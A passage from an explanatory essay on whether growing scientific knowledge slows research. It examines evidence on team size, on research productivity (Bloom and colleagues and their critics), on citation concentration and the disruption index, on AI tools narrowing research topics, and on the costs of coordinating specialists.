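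Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields also became more specialized. Agrawal and colleagues found that the number of subject codes each author had published under in the previous five years fell by 7% relative to the other subfields. The relative fall was only 1% when they followed the same individuals over time. Most of the narrowing therefore came from changes in who was publishing, which fits the idea that people choose early in their careers how broadly to work and rarely change it much. The relative fall was 6% among newcomers five years after their first paper.

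This may also be why the effect on team size took so long. The gap became statistically significant only after about eight years, and then kept growing. Over two decades, other events had plenty of time to affect team size, and with only six subfields in the main comparison, something peculiar to one or two of them could heavily skew the result. Agrawal and colleagues also found the extra growth when they compared the top three, five or ten subfields with all the rest, but the relationship was not statistically significant when they ranked all 33 subfields by Soviet strength.

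The main rival explanation is competition for jobs. Many Soviet mathematicians moved to American and European universities, and scarcer posts and journal space might have pushed others to collaborate. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at Japanese journals, since Japan received no notable influx, and found the same pattern. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), also reports that the effect was unrelated to how many Soviet scholars lived in a country, so local competition for jobs is an unlikely cause. Competition for space in international journals is harder to exclude, because it would have affected mathematicians everywhere, including in Japan.

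Soviet mathematics brought new opportunities as well as more to learn. Diaconis wanted help with a problem he already had, and others may have formed teams because Soviet methods suggested projects worth doing together. Such teams would reflect a benefit of new knowledge rather than a burden. But new opportunities are an incomplete explanation, because on their own they wouldn't obviously account for the increase in specialization among newcomers.

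Even if the burden of knowledge caused all the extra growth, that was only about a third of the increase in team size in the Soviet-rich subfields. Teams grew by 0.29 authors in subfields with little Soviet work to absorb. The ordinary accumulation of knowledge may also have caused some of that increase, but the comparison doesn't measure how much.

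## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Longer training and larger teams wouldn't slow progress if researchers achieved enough extra to make up for them. To check this, economists compare the growth that research produces with the effort put into it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole US economy, and found that growth per researcher had fallen steeply almost everywhere. Charles Jones is a different economist from Benjamin Jones. The figures below come from this 2017 working paper. Bloom and colleagues (2020) changed some of them in the published version but reached the same conclusion.

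### Growth per researcher

The accounting rests on one equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is defined as growth in the chosen measure of output divided by the effective number of researchers. If 100 researchers once kept an industry growing at 2% a year and the same growth now takes 200, research productivity has halved. Many models of economic growth had assumed that research productivity stays constant, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

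In most of their cases, Bloom and colleagues calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with at least four years of college. If a laboratory's budget and salaries both double, the laboratory can still afford only the same number of people. Dividing by a standard wage also gives less weight to weaker researchers, if employers pay them less.

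Computer chips are the clearest case. According to Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of roughly 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treated that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, and found that the effective number of researchers had risen 18-fold. If 18 times as many researchers produce the same growth rate, each one's contribution has fallen to one eighteenth. Spread over 43 years, that is

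ln(18) ÷ 43 ≈ 6.7% a year

or 6.8% with unrounded figures. At that rate, research productivity halves about every ten years.

The estimated fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, they found an eightfold fall. Their broadest measure gave a 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel's spending would give a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

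### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues found large falls in most of their other cases too.

| Measure of output | Period | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in corn yields, counting research on seeds only | 1969–2009 | ×23 | ÷52 | −9.9% |
| Growth in corn yields, including research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | ×5.3 | ÷12 | −6.2% |
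| Growth in cotton yields, including research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | ×1.7 | ×1.7 | +1.3% |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | ×9 | ÷5 | −3.5% |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per clinical-trial publication | 1968–2011 | ×24 | ÷25 | −7.2% |
| Sales growth of 469 listed companies | three decades | ×3.8 | ÷9.2 | −11.1% |
| Growth in US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | ×23 | ÷41 | −5.1% |

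Cotton is an exception, but its research productivity also fell when Bloom and colleagues counted only seed research. For diseases, they couldn't get spending figures, so they measured effort by the number of medical publications. This is a weak substitute, since scientists may have started to publish more papers about the same amount of work. Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial dropped from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

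The company figures are harder to interpret. Research productivity fell by much more than research effort rose, so sales growth must have slowed as well. Companies often grow more slowly as they get bigger, whatever happens to the supply of ideas. Still, the pattern isn't limited to America. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found similar declines among firms in China and Germany.

Total factor productivity is the part of the economy's output that isn't explained by the amount of labour and capital in use. Its growth slowed by a factor of less than two, and the rest of the 41-fold fall comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. On this measure, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

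Research productivity can fall rapidly even when a field is far from exhausted. Chip density rose by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7% a year, so each 1% improvement in density made research only about 0.2% less productive. In the economy as a whole, each 1% improvement made research more than 3% less productive. Research productivity fell so fast in chips because demand for better chips made it worth hiring many more researchers, who used up the available improvements sooner.

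### The choice of yardstick

Counting ideas requires a unit, and Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises output by a constant percentage. They acknowledge that this definition is convenient and that a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, questions why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

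*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) shows that the result for chips reverses depending on how an idea is measured. The number of transistors added to a chip each year was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Research productivity fell 18-fold if an idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if it adds a fixed number. The transistor data don't show which unit is right. Adding a million transistors to a chip would have been astonishing in 1971 but is almost nothing by today's standards.

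Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues changed units between cases. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life gained, because life expectancy had been rising in a roughly straight line, but they measured crop progress in percentages, even though yields had also been rising in a straight line. If researchers choose the unit in which progress has been steady, research productivity has to fall by the same factor that research effort has grown.

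This is a fair criticism of the method, but changing the unit matters much less for crops than for chips. If corn yields rose by the same number of bushels each year, research productivity measured in bushels fell by the same factor as research effort rose, which is 23 for seed research, or 5.3 with crop protection included. Research productivity in corn therefore fell a long way in either unit. Guzey and colleagues do get a small rise for medicine, by a factor of 1.2, by assuming that each further year of life takes many more ideas than the last.

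Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021 that ideas have no natural unit, and that they focus on exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. They argued that if it takes exponentially more research to keep progress linear, exponential growth must be getting harder to achieve. That answers the objection if the question is about growth rates, but it doesn't establish that individual discoveries take more work, which is what most people would understand by ideas getting harder to find.

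### New fields and bad measurements

Even a perfect study of transistors might not tell us much about research in general. An economist studying vacuum tubes a century ago might have found that improvements were getting harder, without knowing that transistors would replace them. As Guzey and colleagues point out, Bloom himself told an interviewer that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it.

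Figures for the whole economy include new fields, but they rely on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. Total factor productivity in the United States fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. In Italy, it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real income per person had doubled. Recessions, badly run companies and regulation can all lower it, and it misses most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia.

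Bloom and colleagues' reply doesn't discuss total factor productivity. Still, the measurement error would have to be very large to account for the whole decline. If official figures captured only half of true growth in the 2000s but all of it in the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth would have had to be 23 times as fast in the 2000s as in the 1930s.

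The chip result is more vulnerable to reasonable changes in assumptions. Guzey and colleagues start from the eightfold fall that Bloom and colleagues found when they counted only semiconductor research. If half of that research was for other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the fall would be fourfold. If the most talented engineers had also moved into software, and those who remained had only a quarter as many ideas each, the fall would disappear. If ageing companies had also become half as good at producing and using ideas, ideas would have become twice as easy to find.

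Guzey and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical exercise and consider it extremely unlikely that the research needed to double chip density stayed constant. Their last assumption differs from the first two. Removing research on solar cells corrects the measurement, because that research doesn't belong in the count. But a company that has become bureaucratic gets less from its researchers, so its research productivity has actually fallen, though not because of a shortage of ideas.

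A fall in research productivity doesn't necessarily slow growth. A forum post, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, points out that if the difficulty of finding ideas were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries ahead of them. Growth has instead accelerated over most of history, because people put more effort into research and became better at it.

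### More patents per research dollar, but less growth

Companies turn research spending into growth by finding ideas and then using them. Bloom and colleagues measured the two steps together. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate them by using patents to count ideas. They linked patents to records of almost all private US employers outside farming to build a panel covering 1977 to 2021. In these data, as in Bloom and colleagues' figures, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

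But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–16. The increase in patents from a 10% rise in a company's R&D spending also grew, from about 2.5% in the late 1970s to 4.6% by the end of the period. These comparisons follow the same companies over time, although other changes within a company could have raised both its spending and its patents.

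Fort and colleagues also explain why studies of listed companies can give a different impression. Those companies' patents per R&D dollar were lower at the end of the period, and their share of US patents also fell, from 63% to 55%. Manufacturing companies' share fell from over 70% to about 30%. The listed companies that Bloom and colleagues studied have therefore become less representative of American invention.

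The patent evidence is mixed. Fort and colleagues ran 18 tests of whether companies were getting fewer patents over time, after allowing for their research inputs. They found a clear decline in only two, but one of those was the most direct test, which compares patents granted with R&D spending.

Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Companies keep some inventions secret, and they may patent minor variations to block competitors. Changes in the law or in how the patent office works can alter the number of patents granted even if researchers' discoveries don't change. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted citations from other companies' patents, as well as "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Citations per R&D dollar rose and then levelled off. Breakthroughs per R&D dollar surged during the computer and internet boom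 and then fell back, but ended higher than they started.

Even if every patent were one idea, the results wouldn't contradict those of Bloom and colleagues. Suppose ten researchers add 10 patents a year to a stock of 100, and a later group of ten adds 15 a year to a stock of 400. Each researcher produces 50% more patents, but the stock grows by 3.75% a year instead of 10%. It has become harder to keep the stock growing at a constant percentage, even though each idea is easier to find.

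For the second step, Fort and colleagues compared growth in a company's stock of patents with growth in its sales per worker. The relationship was positive and didn't weaken over the four decades. This is evidence that companies haven't lost the ability to profit from their inventions. But the comparison uses percentage growth in the stock, so each patent could still be adding less as stocks get larger. The growth in sales per worker that patents didn't explain declined. After 2002, growth common to all companies was relatively low even after allowing for changes in their patents and employment.

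Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be benefiting less from each other's ideas. If so, one possible reason is that specialized knowledge has become harder for outsiders to understand, which would be a failure of integration. But weaker competition or more regulation could also explain it, and the data don't show which is right.

### How much of the decline is due to the burden of knowledge?

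The burden of knowledge could reduce research productivity by making researchers start later, specialize more narrowly and spend more time coordinating. Productivity would also fall if the easier ideas had already been found, or if additional researchers duplicated each other's work or were less able than earlier recruits.

Duplication probably can't explain the whole decline. Even if the growth rate of research effort is halved to allow for it, which Bloom and colleagues consider extreme, research productivity for chips still falls more than fourfold. Their wage adjustment is meant to account for weaker researchers, but it works only if pay reflects ability. Guzey and colleagues give the counterexample of Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year he co-founded Apple. That was only about 22% more than the average male graduate earned.

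Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that companies may also have moved towards defensive research, which protects their market position without adding much to output. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell, a problem that better-trained scientists wouldn't solve.

Part of the decline in research productivity requires no special obstacle to finding ideas. In Benjamin Jones's growth model, each idea adds a fixed amount to productivity, so it takes more and more ideas to sustain the same percentage growth. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and the growth rate is constant, research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it falls by 1% a year, even if no one's expertise has narrowed.

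Nobody has divided the measured decline among these causes, but the effect of later career starts, one part of the burden, can be roughly calculated. Benjamin Jones estimated that later starts reduced great innovators' lifetime potential by 30% over the twentieth century. If every American researcher had lost that much between the 1930s and the 2000s, research productivity would have fallen to 0.7 of its earlier level. Two such falls in a row would about halve productivity, and the measured 41-fold fall is more than five halvings, so lost years would account for roughly a tenth of it.

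The loss from narrower expertise is much less certain, because it depends on how far researchers' ideas rely on breadth, which none of these studies measures. With the invented values used earlier, each researcher has about 10% fewer ideas every time productivity doubles, so it would take more than six doublings to halve research productivity. Even if the true effect is several times larger, other causes would still account for most of the decline. The burden of knowledge is therefore probably a real but minor part of the measured fall, unless narrowness does far more damage than assumed here or coordination, which this calculation leaves out, takes a great deal of effort.

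## Limited attention in large scientific fields

Researchers still have to keep up with their field after they finish training. In science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine, they publish about 3.5 million journal articles a year, according to *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026). Nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of these, so the work researchers build on depends partly on which papers they notice. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that when researchers in a field publish very large numbers of papers, they fall back on the ones they all know already. If so, narrow AI tools that increase the number of specialist results could make useful ones harder to notice, and therefore harder for an integrator to combine.

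### Why more papers can mean less attention for new ones

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. The first is overload. When readers and reviewers have too many new papers to consider each on its merits, they make sense of them by relating them to works they know. A paper that doesn't fit with those works is less likely to get published, read or cited. Authors respond by tying their work to famous papers and citing them, so each new paper adds to the lead of the most cited ones.

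The second is competition among new ideas. In a small field, a good paper can build a following slowly, as a few people cite it and their readers find it in the reference lists. If new papers arrive too fast, they draw those readers away before the following has grown. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile. If sand falls one grain at a time, a single grain occasionally sets off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if the sand pours down quickly, the small slides disrupt each other and none spreads far.

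Chu and Evans looked for these effects in 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations between them. The papers came from the Web of Science, a database of academic publications that divides research into 241 subjects. The researchers measured a field's size by the number of papers it published in a year, and counted only citations from new papers in the same subject. The pattern appeared in electrical and electronic engineering as that field grew.

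| Share of the field's citations going to | 10,000 papers a year | 50,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most-cited 0.1% of papers | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| The most-cited 1% of papers | 8.6% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| The least-cited half of papers | 43.7% | just over 20% | just over 20% |

The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans correlated the order of the top 50 papers in one year with their order in the next. The correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, was 0.25 in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields publishing 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, while annual citations to papers just outside the top 1% fell by about 17% a year, enough to more than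 halve them within four years.

As a field grows, a new paper becomes less likely to ever reach the top 0.1%, and the few that succeed rise faster. Chu and Evans estimate that a successful paper published in 1980 took nine years to reach the top in a field of 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field of 100,000. That is too fast for readers to have discovered the paper through each other's references. Such papers presumably start with a large audience, perhaps because of a well-known author or journal.

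Fields usually grow as they get older, so age could explain some of this. A young field may try many directions and then settle on a set of central works because they are good. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, therefore compared different years within the same subject and controlled for the passage of time. A tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would raise it by 0.18, little more than a third of the gap between 0.25 and 0.74. On this estimate, field size still matters, but probably much less than the raw comparison suggests.

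The supplement also follows individual electrical engineers over time. When their field grew tenfold, the chance that a citation by the same author went to a paper in the top 1% rose by about two percentage points. Experienced researchers changed their habits too, as we'd expect if overload affects everyone. But the top 1%'s share in the table rose by eight points, so most of that rise must have other causes, such as changes in who was publishing.

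Concentrated citations don't always mean that people are ignoring new ideas. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a quick way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. It has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans acknowledge that it would be hard to call the field stagnant. Many people probably cite the paper because they used its method.

New ideas can also succeed within a specialty without becoming famous across the field. An antenna designer, for example, may not need the attention of every electrical engineer. Chu and Evans accept that progress may now happen within specialties, which their 241 subjects are too broad to show. That would reassure specialists, but an outsider looking for results to combine is still likely to miss work that only one specialty knows about.

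### The disruption index

Chu and Evans also asked whether new papers replace older ones as the works people cite. They used the disruption index, which compares citations to a paper with citations to the works in its reference list:

disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper. Researchers often count only citations from the first five years after publication.

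Suppose a paper cites two older works. Over the next five years, six papers cite it but neither of the older works, two cite both it and one of the older works, and two cite only the older works. Its index is (6 − 2) ÷ (6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4. The maximum is 1, when everyone who cites the paper cites none of its sources, and the minimum is −1, when everyone who cites it also cites them. A high score is supposed to mean that the paper made its sources unnecessary, and a low score that it built on them.

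Chu and Evans estimate that 49% of papers score above zero for disruption in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year, compared with 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. The share of a field's papers that rank among the most disruptive 5% overall falls from 8.8% to 3.6% and then to 0.6%. That amounts to 88, 360 and 600 highly disruptive papers a year, so a field 100 times larger produces only about seven times as many. These papers are also harder to find in the largest fields, where they make up one paper in 167, compared with one in 11 in the smallest.

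### Is science becoming less disruptive?

The best-known use of the index is a 2023 *Nature* article by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which found that disruptiveness had fallen steadily. The article covered 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, according to a summary in *Pandora's Box* (2023). Sobkowicz puts the decline at around 90% for papers and 80% for patents.

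Critics think much of this decline comes from gaps in the data. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) points to papers whose reference lists are missing from the database. In the example above, if the database had lost the paper's two references, no later paper could appear to cite them. All eight papers that cite the paper would then count towards F, and its score would jump from 0.4 to 1. Missing lists were more common for older papers, so the average score would fall over time simply because record-keeping improved.

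A bug in plotting software had hidden these papers from the charts in the 2023 article, although the calculations still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed every paper with a score of 1, the decline in papers almost disappeared, and the decline in patents shrank considerably. They also checked 100 papers listed without references in the open database SciSciNet and found that 93 cited earlier work.

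Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, raise a different objection, that longer reference lists lower the index. The average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s, and a longer list is more likely to include a heavily cited work. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited a well-known work, and 30 other papers later cited that work but not the paper. R would rise from 2 to 32, and the index would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, even though citations to the paper itself had not changed. Among 3 million papers published between 1990 and 2009, Petersen and colleagues found that an increase from 5 to 50 references was associated with a fall of about 0.06 in the index.

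Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied to Holst and colleagues by repeating the analysis on the critics' dataset, leaving out every paper without references. The average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, while team size rose by 28 points on the same scale. When they applied the critics' statistical adjustment to their own data, they found a fall of 0.082 in the index, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). The index runs from −1 to 1, so that gap is small, and the index does little to distinguish Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones.

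The reply is more convincing about the quality of the data. Park and colleagues found that the critics' dataset included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books, none of which we'd expect to cite earlier research. Of the 100 papers Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had the references for 45. The 2023 analysis had excluded the other three. Missing references are therefore probably a much smaller problem in the original data than in the critics' data.

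The problem of longer reference lists is harder to dismiss. Park and colleagues also used a version of the index without R, which the popular reference in the example would not affect. This version also fell over time, but it stayed flat in a network with randomly shuffled citations. That comparison isn't very informative, because papers that cite at random rarely cite both a paper and one of its references, whatever the decade. In real research, later papers with longer lists have more chances to cite both, which raises B and lowers even this version of the index. Petersen and colleagues also suggest that self-citation has increased B.

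Nature published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. The title of the reply, *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2026), shows that the critics' claim had become more cautious by then. But *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, an article on the exchange, reports that the critics still think most of the decline goes away once the data are corrected.

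*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, the large majority of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors. It includes studies regardless of the trend they found, but many use the same few databases and versions of the same index, so they may share the same faults. Studies that don't use citations are better evidence. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

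The inventory also lists exceptions. Disruptiveness has risen in fetal surgery and, since 2014, in AI research. Wu and colleagues argue that a purely mechanical fault in the index wouldn't produce such differences. A later study by Petersen and others found no trend beyond noise between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for other changes. Wu and colleagues respond that the steepest decline came earlier.

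The average disruption score has probably fallen, though by how much is very uncertain. It could fall even if researchers were making as many important discoveries as before. In one study in the inventory, which covers 41 million papers, the share scoring above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Adding many ordinary papers to a fixed number of disruptive ones would produce this result.

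It is also unclear what a low score means. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that disruption is too vague to measure, and mentions research in which the index didn't correlate with scientists' assessments of their own papers. For example, a decisive test of a famous theory could score badly however important it was, because people would usually cite the theory along with it. Chu and Evans's results on citation shares and the stability of the top 50 don't use the index, so they are better evidence about attention, though they can't show whether overlooked papers deserved more of it.

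### Do researchers who use AI study fewer topics?

AI helps researchers write papers faster, which gives everyone more to read. AI may also affect what researchers choose to study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature accepted for publication, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

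To identify papers that used AI, they trained BERT, a language model, to classify titles and abstracts. The first training examples came from eight AI journals and conferences, and later ones came from a wider set of publications that the first version of the model had identified as mostly about AI. Experts then labelled a sample of 1,320 papers to test the model. It scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its AI labels that were correct with the share of AI papers it found. It made some odd mistakes, such as classifying a geoscience paper as AI partly because the paper described uncertainty as "deep".

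The program found 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period was before chatbots, so common methods included older techniques for finding patterns in data as well as neural networks. The study misses any use of AI that authors didn't mention, such as asking a chatbot to summarize the literature.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who went on to lead projects did so 1.37 years earlier. But AI papers as a group covered a narrower range of topics. To measure this, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same discipline, and measured the distance from the centre of each group to its furthest paper. Over 1,000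 repetitions, the typical distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers.

Hao and colleagues also measured engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. If ten papers cite one work, there are 45 possible links, so nine actual links would give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers citing AI work, which in this example would leave about seven links. They call such papers "lonely crowds", because many of them cite a popular result without building on each other. This matters for integration because researchers who don't know about each other's results can't reconcile them. But the measure only captures citations, and researchers may talk to each other without citing each other.

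Hao and colleagues claim in their abstract that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but they compared equal numbers of AI papers and other papers, which doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would have without AI. Adding AI papers to the literature can't by itself remove any topics. The overall range would shrink only if researchers gave up more unusual projects to work on the AI ones, which is plausible but would need separate evidence. Some of the 4.63% difference could also come from shared vocabulary, since abstracts that mention neural networks may look alike even when their subjects differ.

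The career advantages are also only correlations. Scientists who use AI may already have had more money, better collaborators or more ambition. Prolific scientists are also more likely to count as AI users, because Hao and colleagues include anyone who has published an AI paper. Suppose every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, and AI had no effect on output. Someone with 100 papers would have a 63% chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with 10 papers only about a 10% chance, so AI users would still look more productive. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes some of these explanations less likely, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

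They did find a clue to why AI papers cluster. AI use was more common where data were abundant, but it had almost no relationship with how popular a topic already was or how much priority funders gave it. AI users may therefore gather around certain topics because their tools work there. Chu and Evans describe a different mechanism, in which overloaded readers gather around famous papers because they can't read everything. Better ways of finding papers would help those readers but wouldn't produce data on neglected topics.

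### What if everyone gets the same advice?

AI could also narrow research by giving everyone similar advice. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) explores this with a computer simulation of research teams. Each team's strategy is a set of yes-or-no choices, and how well one choice works can depend on the others. A team can copy its most successful neighbour, try changing a choice within its own specialty, or ask an AI system. The AI advises only on computational choices, such as how to analyse data, not on matters such as how to involve patients in a trial.

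A small invented example shows why identical advice can be harmful. Suppose drug teams choose between two prediction methods and two test animals, and the combinations have these values:

| | Mice | Rats |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Method 2 | 1 | 8 |

Method 1 has a higher average value than method 2 (5.5 versus 4.5), so an AI without information about a team's other choices would recommend it to everyone. Teams using rats would then do better by switching to mice, and everyone would end up with a value of 6. From that point, changing only the method or only the animal would lower the value, so nobody would discover the combination worth 8. If the AI took each team's animals into account, it would recommend method 2 to the teams with rats. Those teams would reach 8, and the others could copy them.

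In the full simulation, uniform advice helped only when teams used the AI in moderation and could make the computational choices largely independently of their other choices. Otherwise, teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Having the AI choose at random among several good recommendations didn't help much outside these easily divided problems. Personalized advice helped under a much wider range of conditions, though by varying amounts.

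These results depend on the model's assumptions that every team knows exactly how well its strategy is working, that the network of neighbours never changes, and that the problem stays the same. Real researchers may not learn for years whether a choice was good. That delay could make shared advice more harmful, because they'd be slow to notice when it didn't suit them, or less harmful, because they'd have less reason to copy whoever seemed to be ahead.

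The assumption that AI gives everyone similar advice is plausible. Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that leading models from four companies make very similar mistakes in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. Consulting a second company's model may therefore add less variety than people expect. But the simulation only shows what could happen under certain conditions, and Fazelpour and colleagues didn't measure whether real scientists are converging.

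### Could AI help people notice more?

The same technology might widen attention. An AI reading tool could go through all 100,000 papers that a large field publishes in a year and pick out an obscure one based on its content, even if no one had cited it. That would relieve the overload that Chu and Evans describe. The success of personalized advice in the simulation is mildly encouraging, since a good reading tool would also take account of what each researcher is working on. But a tool that ranks papers by citations would reinforce the concentration of attention on papers that are already highly cited, and so might a language model trained on text that mentions famous papers far more often than obscure ones. Hao and colleagues' results don't settle whether AI reading tools widen attention, because their method can't detect people using AI to read.

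One test would use papers that were overlooked for years and then turned out to be important. Researchers could give an AI tool only the literature available while one of these papers was still overlooked, describe a problem that the paper helps to solve, and see whether the tool finds it. The tool's model would have to be trained only on text from before the paper became well known, because later text might reveal that the paper was important.

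A randomized trial could show whether such tools change what people do. It would need to randomly assign whole research communities to use the tool or not, because people can each read more widely while their field as a whole narrows. If ten researchers each cite five little-known papers, together they may cite 50 different papers, or only five if the tool gave them all the same ones. The trial should therefore count the different works that each community cites, as well as the share of citations going to the top 1%. Chu and Evans's estimate provides a rough benchmark for a large effect. Reducing that share by two percentage points would offset the effect of a tenfold increase in field size on individual electrical engineers.

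Even a wider spread of citations could be misleading, since AI can fill a reference list with obscure papers the author has never opened. The trial would also have to check whether people used what they found. For instance, the researchers could ask them to explain how a cited result changed their experiment and have a specialist in that subject judge the answer.

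## The cost of combining knowledge across disciplines and institutions

Finding an overlooked result in another field helps only if someone can combine it with the rest of the work. Jones's growth model leaves out the cost of doing so, but Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is usually what limits specialization.

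### How far specialization pays

Large cities have many paediatricians with the same skills. Becker and Murphy point out that if specialization depended mainly on the size of the market, as Adam Smith thought, each of these paediatricians would have taken up a different set of diseases. They don't, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several narrow specialists to find out. Paediatricians do specialize in conditions such as cancer and liver disease, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat.

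In the model, a team of n people shares out a fixed range of tasks equally. People with fewer tasks get better at each one, so output per person rises with the size of the team. So does each person's coordination cost:

net output per person = A × n^θ − λ × n^β

Here A is productivity, which grows with general knowledge, and θ describes how quickly the gains from specialization increase. λ sets the level of coordination costs, and β sets how steeply they rise as the team grows. This example uses invented values: A = 12, θ = 0.5, λ = 3 and β = 1.

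| Team size | Output per person before coordination | Coordination cost per person | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 3 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 6 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 29.4 | 18 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 36.0 | 27 | 9.0 |

The best team size is four. A fifth specialist would raise each person's output by 2.8 but the output each loses to coordination by 3. With nine specialists, each person achieves no more than someone working alone, despite being three times as productive before coordination losses. (The formula subtracts 3 even for a lone worker, but removing that from every row wouldn't change the best size.) If the four could somehow share everything they knew, each would keep the full 24.

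At the best team size, coordination always takes the same fraction of output, θ/β, which is half in this example. If better tools doubled A, the best team would have 16 members, each producing 96 and losing 48 to coordination. Each would still be four times as productive as before. In this model, coordination therefore takes a share of the gains from better tools but doesn't cap them. A cap would require something the formula leaves out, such as a number of specialties beyond which nobody could coordinate the work.

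Becker and Murphy support their theory with examples and don't measure coordination costs. They also acknowledge that some of the examples have other explanations. For instance, two paediatricians who seem to have the same skills may differ in quality. Their broad definition of coordination costs includes people shirking, or demanding a larger share because the others can't finish without them. A program like AlphaFold does neither, so replacing a specialist with one could remove some of these costs, but not the risk that someone misunderstands the result.

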